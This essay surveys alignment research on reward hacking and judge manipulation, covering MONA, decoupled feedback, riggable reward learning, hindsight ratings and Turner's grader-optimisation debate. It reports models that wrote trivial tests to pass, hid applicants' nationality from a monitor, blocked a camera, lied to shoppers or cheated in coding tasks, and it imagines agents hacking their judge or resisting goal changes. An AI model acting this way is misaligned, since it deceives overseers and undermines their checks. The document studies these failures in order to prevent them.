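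But a developer cannot work out from this reasoning where to set the limit. A safety margin is a distance from the breaking point, so nobody can judge whether a margin is large enough without knowing where that point is. The quantilizer's bound avoids this problem because it holds wherever the errors are, but it requires a trusted distribution and an estimate of that distribution's average error. Maier and colleagues offer no comparable calculation.

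A limit on a model's size or total training may also be broader than the argument requires. A developer could train a model extensively on mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and only lightly on human approval. Passing the checker is also a proxy, as Maier and colleagues could reply, but a flawed proof is much less likely to get past a good checker than a flattering answer is to please a tired evaluator.

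Developers would also face commercial pressure to exceed any fixed limit. Ratings can keep rising after more training has started to reduce true value, so a developer who judges its products by user approval will still see a reason to train a little further.

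## Ratings the agent cannot gain by influencing

Limiting how hard an agent optimises makes it less likely to find a way to influence its judge, but the agent still gains if it finds one. Several proposals do not limit optimisation and instead change which judgement counts, so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the judge.

### Ratings for actions that Arthur does not take

Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, takes the action that he predicts Hugh would rate highest. Suppose he can either do nothing or hack Hugh, for instance by showing him an argument that gives him alien values and a high opinion of Arthur. Four ratings then matter, here with invented numbers:

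| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from Hugh after the hack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hack Hugh | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the rating it actually receives would hack Hugh, because it would get 1 for hacking him and 0.6 for doing nothing. Christiano's design gives Arthur no credit for changing who does the rating, because the same Hugh has to rate both actions, including the one Arthur doesn't take. If Hugh is his normal self, he rates doing nothing 0.6 and the hack 0, so Arthur doesn't hack him.

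In another of Christiano's examples, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. An agent that wants a high rating takes X, because it earns 0.1 more than Y would have. Arthur takes Y, because Hugh rates it higher than X with or without the increase.

But Arthur may be unsure which Hugh will supply the ratings. If he assigns probability p to the hacked Hugh, the expected rating is 0.6 × (1 − p) for doing nothing and p for hacking, so he hacks Hugh if p is above 0.375. Expecting to hack Hugh therefore gives Arthur a reason to do it, and the expectation can be self-fulfilling. Christiano accepts that this could happen, but thinks the main danger comes from outsiders. Someone who planned to displace Hugh could "approve" of whatever actions would help them do so.

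To prevent this, designers can define the rating as the one Hugh would give if the action never happened. Arthur then gains nothing by acting to change Hugh. However, this depends on having the right kind of data. If Arthur learns only from ratings entered after he has acted, he may conclude that seizing the terminal used to enter them earns full approval. Christiano agrees that this version is much weaker. The definition also doesn't help when Hugh is wrong, since he may give a high rating to a plan with a convincing fake diamond even if Arthur hasn't influenced him.

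### Actions too small to hold a plan

Christiano's other protection is to make each action small. If an action is a single movement or a few bits sent to a motor, it can't contain a whole plan for seizing control. An action also gets no credit for the ratings of later actions, so Arthur has no reason to begin a takeover that he can't finish in one step.

What counts as one step depends on the model of the world that Arthur has learned. A single command could start a network attack that cuts off Hugh's terminal immediately and takes weeks to gain control of it. Arthur's model might treat the whole attack as the result of one action.

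A more ordinary problem is that a paragraph of text, though a small action by most standards, can contain an argument that changes Hugh's mind. Asking how he would have rated the paragraph if Arthur had never sent it doesn't help much, because Hugh has to read it to rate it, and a simulated Hugh would be just as exposed to the argument.

The designers could shrink each action further, to a single letter, which couldn't persuade anyone. But Hugh can't judge a letter without knowing what the sentence is for, so he would be judging a plan again. Christiano thinks this version of the problem is easier, because people can watch a plan unfold and take other precautions. He worries more about whether many small, approved actions would add up to sensible behaviour on a large scale.

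### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected total of later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + the judge's approval now.

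The approval is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn to take actions that help much later, but only if the judge can see in advance why they are useful.

Suppose tampering with a sensor looks slightly odd to the judge, who gives it 0.1 less approval, but it lets the agent collect an extra reward of 1 at the next step. Ordinary training reinforces the tampering, because the agent gains 0.9 overall. MONA discourages it, even if the judge doesn't know what the tampering is for, because the extra reward doesn't count towards the step that made it possible.

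Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later states and rewards. It gains nothing from influencing the judge now so that she gives higher ratings later. It still gains from making her think well of its current action, so MONA does not protect against flattery within a single answer.

In one of the three settings used to test MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. An automated rater scored the tests for validity and correctness, and the model earned a reward when its program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its program could pass without solving the problem. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on high-quality tests that the model never saw.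 The pattern held over ten training runs of each method. Both methods used the same rewards, and the only difference was that ordinary training also counted the program's reward towards writing the tests.

In another setting, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their finances only 70 per cent of the time. Models with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor rarely penalised them. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the scores fell sharply.

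The models had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. One Welsh and one English applicant each earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The Welsh applicant's summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the English applicant's described how little disposable income she had. With MONA, models scored about as well as they could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

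The monitor may have had little to do with this apparent evasion. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still concealed it. They suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training began.

The last setting was a grid on which an agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far ahead used one box to block the camera's view, then pushed both boxes into the hole. A MONA agent delivered one box, as its designers intended. Its approval came from a formula based on the desired behaviour, so it reflected much better foresight than most judges have. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do well. Even with a lot of noise, they could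 find a planning horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

### How much the judge has to notice

In the programming task, MONA gave the model no reason to prefer easy tests, but a rater that judged only correctness would have given it no reason to avoid them. The researchers had told the rater to judge correctness. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he thought the rater also favoured thorough tests a little, and that this was probably the main reason the easy ones didn't appear. The researchers did not run the experiment with a rater that ignored thoroughness.

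Lindner considers the rater a reasonable stand-in for a person, who might find ten nearly identical tests odd without knowing what was wrong with them. That seems fair, but it makes the claim for MONA more modest. The rater doesn't have to detect the trick, but it does have to rate the trick's first step slightly lower than honest work. If it rates both equally, the result depends on how the model behaved before training.

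MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, some models wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than those spread over several steps, and advise designers to make each step no larger than a judge can evaluate accurately.

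Filan raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo about the judge's foresight. To approve of an action, the judge has to imagine where it leads, and she can be wrong about whether that outcome is good. Suppose an AI writes the opening paragraph of a book. The judge imagines the finished book, which contains propaganda for AI, but she either doesn't recognise the propaganda or thinks the book will sell well. She then approves of the paragraph, which rewards the first step of a long manipulative plan. MONA can't prevent this, but it does prevent rewards for plans whose appeal depends on events she didn't foresee, and those plans probably include the most dangerous ones.

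### What the short horizon costs

A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training. A judge who rejects every plan she can't understand will reject some excellent ones. For example, AlphaGo's famous move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the experts who watched it at first thought it was a blunder.

The agent can still do more than copy its judge. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the result an expert could expect to achieve after the action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the judge's foresight is perfect, the agent does as well as any agent could, but real judges have much less foresight than this.

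Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking before it does serious harm. They intend it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable. Designers can also let the agent count rewards a few steps ahead, which tends to improve its performance but gives it more opportunity for reward hacking.

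The approval must also come from a prediction, not from what actually happens. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the copy's success as the approval. The summarising agent had no future self to cooperate with, but it learned to influence the fixed copy instead. It again used the tone of the summary to signal the applicant's nationality, and the copy's decisions followed that signal.

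Asking better forecasters has a similar weakness. If the judge sets up a prediction market, traders may notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, without telling her that nobody intended this trick. She would then unknowingly approve of it. At the extreme, a judge who waits for the real outcome and bases her approval on it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

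### Rating a state from somewhere else

The agent's location can matter as much as the timing of a rating. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot gets all its evidence about the shower while standing in it, so nothing contradicts the reading. An agent that treats rewards only as evidence, not as the goal, can still mistake the shower for a high-reward state because it can't tell which readings are faulty.

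Their solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. In state s, it receives a rating of some state s′, or a blank if nobody can rate s′ from s. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

Suppose that ratings are wrong only when the agent receives them in a corrupt state, and that there are at most q corrupt states. The agent can then find the true reward of s′ if it can receive ratings of s′ in either

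- at least one state that the designers know to be safe, such as their laboratory, or
- more than 2q different states.

If q is 2, five states are enough, because at most two of them can give a wrong rating and the other three outvote them. Everitt and colleagues prove that if one of these conditions holds for every state, and the agent can get from any state to any other, its average loss per step shrinks to zero over time. The loss is measured against an agent that knew the truth from the start.

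Some ways of teaching an agent fit these conditions better than others. Stories can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them almost anywhere. People can give it careful evaluations whenever it is back in the laboratory. An agent that learns by watching a person act mostly learns about situations that person could reach from where she is, so it may get too few independent views of each situation.

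Decoupled feedback makes it pointless to hijack a sensor in one place, as long as enough ratings from elsewhere contradict it. It helps much less with errors that are the same everywhere. A fake diamond may fool the vault's owner whether the agent asks her in the vault or in the laboratory, and if the agent has changed her standards, she will apply the changed standards in both places. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. Their experiments tested quantilizers, not decoupled feedback, so the paper's case for decoupled feedback rests on the proof.

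### Actions that may not shift the evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrict what the agent may do. Their agent uses rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, and has two sets of beliefs:

- B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s.
- C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) for all the functions that give state s a utility of r produces C(r | s), the probability that s really deserves r.

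With a working sensor, the two probabilities agree. If the agent fixes the sensor at the maximum, it becomes certain to observe the maximum, but the state is no more likely to deserve it. The agent may therefore take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action could lead to. It follows that

C(u) = sum over all r of B(r | s) × C(u | s, r).

The left side is the agent's current belief in u, and the right side is the belief it expects to have after seeing the reward. An action that passes the test can't shift this expectation, though the agent may still learn from the reward. Everitt and Hutter compare this with a fridge: deciding to look inside gives you no evidence about whether there is milk, but looking does.

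The main theorem is that the value of any permitted action is the average utility of its results according to the agent's present beliefs. The agent therefore gains nothing by tampering with the evidence, much like an observation-utility agent.

For example, a chess agent can reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth 1. Without the rule, it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second possibility, so the agent expects to become convinced that losing is good, and gives this plan a value of 1. The rule forbids the plan. The agent then values a loss at

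2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

and prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: working, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward (−3), or stuck at the highest reward (3). The agent could move to any state and considered ten possible utility functions. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out C from two states the designers knew to be sound, and in most versions the rule allowed it to choose only states with a working sensor.

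The proof and the simulation cover a single action followed by a single reward. The designers also need a suitable set of utility functions, and beliefs B and C that agree whenever the sensor works. Even then, the rule doesn't exclude all tampering. If the two possibilities in the chess example were equally likely, reversing the sensor would leave both probabilities unchanged after a loss, and the agent would learn exactly the wrong goal. The agent would have no incentive to reverse the sensor, but nothing would stop it from doing so.

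In this model, the judge always gives the right reward and only the signal can go wrong. If the rule were extended to changes in the judge, it would forbid the drug, because the agent would predict a rating that its beliefs about her values don't support, but it would also forbid the music lessons.

### When an agent can choose what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while acting on it. In its example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so a child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 and one who wants to be a doctor gets 1.

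Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It asks its mother, and so chooses its own goal while appearing to learn it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if the probability-weighted average of the goals that the agent might learn is the same whatever the agent does.

A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. Facts about the environment then determine the goal, or at least the probability of each goal, and the agent's actions can only give it evidence about those facts. In symbols,

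P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and seen, and μ is one way the environment might be. What the agent does can change P(μ | h), its belief about the environment, but not P(R | μ), the link between the environment and the goal.

If the child knows that its parents agree, but not which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer. If instead each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is only unriggable. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides its career.

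Unriggable processes can still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can switch its goal to a win for its opponent. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for White or for Black, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

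A riggable process can even make an agent do something that is worse by every goal it might learn. If the child loses 1 point under either goal by asking the mother, it still asks her, because it gets 9 points as a banker and would get only 1 as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to use a counterfactual to make any process for learning a reward function uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope an hour from now. It can write its own and put it in the envelope. If it instead has to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by doing this. Christiano's rating of an action that never happens works similarly.

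They tested the idea on a small grid where the child, now a robot, could walk to either parent, some money or a stethoscope. Each step reduced the robot's reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's goal was the one the mother would have given if the robot had walked straight to her, and the researchers counted this as the correct goal for both agents.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's estimate of its score | Ordinary agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
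| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely from each parent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent knew what its mother would say but wasted steps asking her, because only her actual answer could set its goal. In the second, it knew that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it avoided both and went for the money. In the third, it asked its father because he was closer. The counterfactual agent went directly to the right object when it knew the mother's answer, and asked her when it didn't.

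This protection makes corrections harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable. The designers therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". An agent that follows what its owner would have wanted if the agent had not been there also can't use anything she learns with its help, even when that help is honest.

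### Ratings given after the consequences

Judges who rate actions in advance have to predict the results, and an agent can raise its ratings by making their predictions too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", proposes asking for the rating afterwards. The user talks to an AI adviser and makes a decision, a separate model simulates what happens next, and the user rates the adviser after seeing the simulated result.

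Most of the experiments concern a shopping assistant. The shopper chooses between three products but depends on the assistant for information about them. The shopper's true score is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks a feature they needed. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. Someone who pays 500 for a suitable product when the cheapest one costs 400 scores 0.8.

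The researchers trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons and used a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the shopper and simulate the results. When the shopper rated the assistant immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. When the shopper rated it with hindsight, both rose and the true score became positive. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

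Training on immediate ratings also reduced the true score for advice on restaurants and courses, and training on hindsight ratings again improved it. In an online study with real users, hindsight training led to better outcomes and higher satisfaction. The simulated results are clear, but the shopper's needs were simple and false claims were easy to expose. An adviser whose mistakes take ten years to appear would be much harder to simulate.

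Hindsight makes a false promise worthless to the agent if the user finds out it was false, but it doesn't discourage the agent from lying about things the user never discovers, such as the existence of a better product. Liang and colleagues compared limited hindsight with full information about the results, and found that ratings followed true scores most closely with full information.

If the designers wait for real consequences before collecting a rating, the agent could manipulate the rater in the meantime by hiding defects, arranging what she sees, or changing her standards. Liang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by simulating the consequences with a model that doesn't see what the assistant told the user. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the assistant can't make it more favourable by describing the product differently.

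Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback, and cite their loan experiment with the fixed decision-maker as an example of how it fails. They would rather rely on the judge's foresight and use other methods to correct her mistakes about single steps. The better choice probably depends on what the agent can affect. A shopping assistant that talks to someone for five minutes can damage her expectations more than her later judgement, so hindsight seems to suit it well. An agent that works with the vault's owner for months can corrupt her later judgement more easily than her expectations, and she would give the drug an excellent rating in hindsight.

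The designers could instead show her a simulation of the whole plan and ask her to rate it before the agent acts. She would then judge the plan by her present standards, and the agent could not exploit anything in the real world that the simulator leaves out. But Farquhar and colleagues place this method near the unsafe end of their range, because with a perfect simulator the incentives resemble those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also shares the SmartVault's weakness, because a plan that would fool her cameras can fool her in the simulation too.

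## The proposal to stop aiming agents at ratings

Arthur gains nothing by hacking Hugh if the rating that counts is the one Hugh would have given without being hacked, but Arthur still looks for plans that Hugh would rate highly. In 2022, Alex Turner argued that the mistake is giving an agent this aim at all. He proposed that designers stop motivating agents to get high outputs from any evaluator, however wise or well protected.

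### Wanting diamonds and wanting high ratings

Turner imagines designers who want an AI to make an enormous number of diamonds. They build it from an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which rates each plan by how many diamonds it will lead to. If everything goes as intended, the actor's only goal is a high rating. Turner calls this grader optimisation. The resulting agent makes diamonds only while that is the best way to get a high rating, and it is always looking for a plan that the grader would mistakenly rate higher.

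An agent that aims at ratings can exploit a grader's mistakes even if the grader is hypothetical. For example, a plan's rating could be the one Albert Einstein would give it if he thought about it for a while. The agent can't drug or bribe Einstein, but it can look for a plan that would have confused him. Dewey's observation-utility design doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason. An agent that scores futures with the box's current program has no reason to tamper with the box, but if it wants a high score, it has a reason to find futures that the program misjudges.

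The term "grader optimiser" covers only agents whose main or only aim is the rating. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimiser, but he would be if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. The term also doesn't cover training in which people grade a system's behaviour, because in Turner's disputed view a system shaped by grades need not aim for high grades.

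Turner thinks that calling this an example of Goodhart's law misses something, because simple goals don't seem to make the problem easier. An evaluator of dog-petting or strawberry-moving would be about as hard to secure against a vastly more intelligent agent as an evaluator of everything people value, so he blames the design rather than the complexity of human values. He also compares two fanatics, one who loves pink diamonds and one who loves white diamonds. Both would keep making diamonds however intelligent they became, but an agent that wants high estimates of diamond production would eventually stop. The example favours his case, since a pink diamond is still a diamond.

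### The two children

A mother wants her son, who has been misbehaving at school, to take his education seriously. Suppose she can make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child.

At first they behave alike. Evaluation-child consults a mental model of his mother, which rates each plan for hard work and good behaviour and adds the two ratings together. As the model improves, it starts to reflect her crush on his gym teacher, which makes her unknowingly overrate plans that put the boy near the teacher. He works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. Much later, he understands her judgement well enough to discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes the model return 10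 million, while a good day at school gets 8 or 9.

Value-child has no use for the scribbles, because they don't involve any work. Turner accepts that value-child might go wrong in other ways as he becomes more capable. But he doesn't search for gaps in his mother's judgement, whereas evaluation-child does, even though his mother gave him exactly the motive she chose.

### Planning without seeking the highest rating

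Value-child still has to compare plans somehow, so the optimizer's curse might affect him too. Turner agrees that value-child rates plans, but says that value-child doesn't aim for high ratings, and that this changes which plans he considers.

Turner sketches a diamond-loving agent that starts with a plan to do nothing. One part of the agent, which has learned what plausible plans look like, suggests five changes. The agent predicts the consequences of each and adopts the first change that should lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until no suggestion helps. It compares plans at every step but never tries to find the highest-rated possible plan.

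The agent can also plan its own thinking. In Turner's story, value-child finds his friends at school discussing a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through his maths lesson, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. He could avoid a dangerous line of thought in the same way. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position in the discussion that followed, makes a similar point about search. An agent that considers only what would happen if it carried out a given plan will be fooled by a sufficiently misleading one. If it also considers what would happen if it chose by rating every possible plan, it can foresee that the top-rated plan would be misleading and use another method.

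Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. One critic suggested that he might read about brain surgery, decide that it would make him more hard-working, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed, but said that value-child makes such errors by accident and would rather avoid them. Turner also accepts that one part of an agent might mislead another, as when a taste for luxury leads the agent to see a gold laptop as a way to help the economy. He conjectures that this will disappear in sufficiently intelligent agents.

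Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that people already work roughly like value-child and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas just as often. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts may be more common than he had assumed, but noted that in most of these cases other people had shaped the ideas to win converts. The objection seems serious, because an agent can't set out to avoid misleading ideas unless it can recognise them.

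### What Turner rejects and how sure he is

Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of equal ability, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the agent. Both figures are subjective estimates. His main reason is that evaluating a plan is no longer easier than producing one when the producer knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to exploit it. If he is right, Leike and colleagues' second assumption fails where designers need it most. Adding evaluators, or improving the evaluator along with the agent, doesn't remove the agent's incentive to exploit them.

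He therefore rejects:

- approval-directed agents such as Arthur, if they can choose from a rich set of actions;
- agents whose ultimate goal is the approval of an "amplified" judge, meaning a person whose abilities designers have extended, for instance with AI assistants;
- forms of indirect normativity in which an AI looks for plans that an idealised judge would rate highly;
- agents whose goal is for a system that reports another AI's knowledge to say that the diamond is in the room.

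Turner concedes that an approval-directed agent with a small set of actions should have little opportunity to mislead its judge, though it may have other problems. If Arthur can make only ten simple movements, Hugh has only ten ratings to get right at each step. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, or about 300 words, even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^900 possible sequences. Most are nonsense, but Turner expects a capable agent to find some that are seriously manipulative.

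A rule is also safe if it gives 1 to a single plan, written out in full beforehand, and 0 to everything else. But it has little use, because the designers must already know what the agent should do.

Turner makes another exception for an AI that works out which program a wise and altruistic society would recommend, runs it and shuts itself down. Dai replied that an idealised judge could achieve the same thing by rating exactly that plan 1 and all others 0. Turner called this a good point but still tentatively preferred his own version, because the judge might not be able to tell whether a plan really ran the right program. So in some cases it makes little difference whether an agent follows a recommendation or seeks a rating.

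### Shah's reply: values can be wrong too

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks Turner's argument is important for anyone who plans to build agents that search for highly rated plans, but he doesn't accept that designers should therefore try to build value-child. Turner's comparison assumes that value-child has the right values from the start, and Shah asks how value-child got them.

Shah argues that any capable AI acts on strongly selected plans. Designers want this selection to favour good outcomes, and in nearly all promising proposals the information about what is good comes from people. If some of that information gets lost or distorted, the selection will favour something slightly different, and strong selection can turn a slight difference into a disaster. Evaluation-child goes wrong by finding a plan that tricks his mother, whereas value-child goes wrong by learning the wrong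 value. He might become "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work and so, without deceiving anyone, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

An AI trained to make diamonds could go wrong in the same way. If its designers reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds, they may teach it to want pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks because these thoughts led to diamonds during training, it might fill the universe with clear quartz once it is powerful enough.

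Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as a large collection of learned influences on a person's decisions. Someone who values sweets has thousands of these influences, such as a tendency to reach for a sweet when he sees one or to plan to get some when he is hungry. He would still value sweets if he lost a few of these tendencies. Turner's brother cares about him imperfectly, but Turner believes his brother would give him a good future even if his brother became a superintelligent dictator.

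Shah replies that he never thought the danger was losing a few influences. A wish for quartz is a wish for the wrong thing, and a capable agent will pursue it effectively. This seems to answer the example of the sweets. The brother is a harder case, because his affection appears to be both imperfect and reliable. But evolution shaped how people care for relatives over a very long time, and nobody understands the mechanism well enough to build it into a machine.

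Shah also doubts that an agent is safer because it considers only two or three plans. Its safety depends on how it generates them. If they closely resemble plans that people have already tried, experience offers some protection, but the agent can't do anything very new. If they come from a set of safe plans, someone has to identify that set. If the agent's values select them, the designers again need to know that those values are right. If nothing selects them strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable. An agent that compares three plans, each chosen by a hidden search through a million, faces much the same errors as one that compares all three million openly.

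### Byrnes on motives and values

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thought that Turner had confused two ways for an agent to have an evaluator. In the first, the agent carries out plans that its evaluator rates highly. This is almost a tautology for people, since it means that they do what they feel motivated to do. In the second, the agent thinks about its own evaluator and looks for ways to make its output high, much as a hedonist looks for pleasant feelings. An agent of the first kind may be thinking only about diamonds. Turner agreed that only the second kind is a grader optimiser.

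This clarifies the agent's motive, but the designers still need to know which value training has instilled. A programmer wants diamonds as the programmer understands them, an agent with its own values wants diamonds as the agent understands them, and a grader optimiser wants diamonds as the grader understands them. If these understandings differ, the programmer will think either kind of agent has found a loophole, while an agent with its own values will think it has found a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes argues that the agent with its own values seems free of conflict only because the description leaves out the programmer.

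He also suggested that Turner's complaints apply mainly to simple evaluators that never change. An evaluator that combined a billion learned patterns could lose a few, like the taste for sweets, and still work, and it could mark a plan down for seeming suspicious. After the two talked, Turner blamed the apparent disagreement on his own unclear writing. He then specified that a grader optimiser's main or only aim is the grader's output.

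### One problem or two?

Foster defends Turner's proposal on the grounds that it requires designers to succeed at one task instead of two. To build an agent that values diamonds, designers have to make its decisions really depend on diamonds. To get diamonds from a grader optimiser, they have to make its decisions really depend on the ratings, and they also need an evaluator that it cannot exploit. If they achieve only the first, the agent has the motive they intended, but that motive still gives it a reason to fool the evaluator.

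Shah thinks that both designs face the same difficulty of judging an AI's plans accurately. If designers can't tell real diamonds from pictures of them, they will reward the wrong behaviour and instil the wrong value, but if they always can, they already have the evaluator that a grader optimiser needs. Shah calls this argument loose and acknowledges that an 80 per cent solution might be good enough to instil a value, while a grader optimiser might need one that is more than 99 per cent complete.

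Much of the dispute depends on whether that gap exists, and the following example favours Turner. Suppose the vault's owner approves 1,000 plans during training, ten of them by mistake. If the ten mistakes have nothing in common, the 990 correct approvals will probably outweigh them. But a grader optimiser that searches a million plans with the same error rate has about 10,000 mistaken approvals to choose from, and it needs only one.

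But suppose all ten mistakes involved convincing fakes. Then wanting a diamond on camera fits all 1,000 approvals, while wanting a diamond in the vault fits only 990. More data of the same kind would strengthen the evidence for the wrong value. Turner's side has to show that training can produce a good enough value even when the judge keeps making the same kind of mistake, and that this value stays good as the agent becomes more capable. Shah's side has to show either that an evaluator can withstand an agent trying to fool it, or that instilling a value requires an equally good evaluator. Shah offered to reconsider if someone found a way to instil values that didn't also solve the evaluator's problem, or a failure of grader optimisers with no equally likely counterpart in agents with their own values.

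Foster suggested that researchers might learn to read a model's reasons from its internal workings. They could then reward plans made for the right reasons, even if the plans were too complicated to judge. Shah replied that he would count this as accurate evaluation. Foster still thought agents with their own values were more promising on balance, while Shah thought neither design was clearly better.

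Designers often don't know what they want, and Shah sees one advantage in ratings in such cases. A judge who isn't yet sure whether she prefers diamonds or sapphires can give the highest rating to a plan that helps her find out. An agent that already aims for diamonds has no reason to wait for her answer, and may try to stop her from changing its goal.

### Training a value without a wish for approval

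Turner advises the mother to give her son sweets and praise when he works hard, explain what they are for, and show him films with hard-working heroes. For an AI, he suggests starting with a model that learned the concept of a diamond in its early training, then rewarding it when it collects diamonds. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that it is easy to describe plausible training of this sort that doesn't need a robust evaluator. The feedback has to be right only about the situations that occur during training, which are far fewer than the plans a capable agent could think of. Turner expects the agent to protect its values once it is intelligent enough to influence its own training, but if those values are slightly wrong, it will protect the errors too.

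Foster points out that in OpenAI's early experiments with human feedback, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without ever defining one, and he describes the result as a direct goal. But the same kind of training in those experiments also produced the robot that learned to put its hand in front of the camera. That robot could learn the wrong behaviour without wanting approval, so the example supports Shah's claim that a judge's blind spots can end up in the agent's own goals.

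Training can discourage a wish for approval only if it includes cases where that wish and the intended value lead to different behaviour. Foster gives the example of a video game in which an agent collects a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach that end earn the same rewards. Moving the coin makes their rewards differ. Similarly, the SmartVault's designers could use fakes they know about, and reward the AI for protecting the real diamond even when a fake would satisfy the owner. They can't do this with a fake that nobody can recognise.

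In Anthropic's 2025 experiment with programming tasks, telling a model that cheating was acceptable removed most of its other misbehaviour. This instruction changed what the model learned from rewarded cheating without making the rewards more accurate. The result gives Turner's side some support, because it suggests that designers can influence a model's values without improving the evaluator. But the model still cheated, so Shah's concern about mistaken rewards also applies.

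MONA also suggests that a judge doesn't always need to be nearly perfect, since the rater in its programming task didn't have to recognise the model's trick. But Farquhar and colleagues measured behaviour on particular tasks, which is weak evidence about what a model values.

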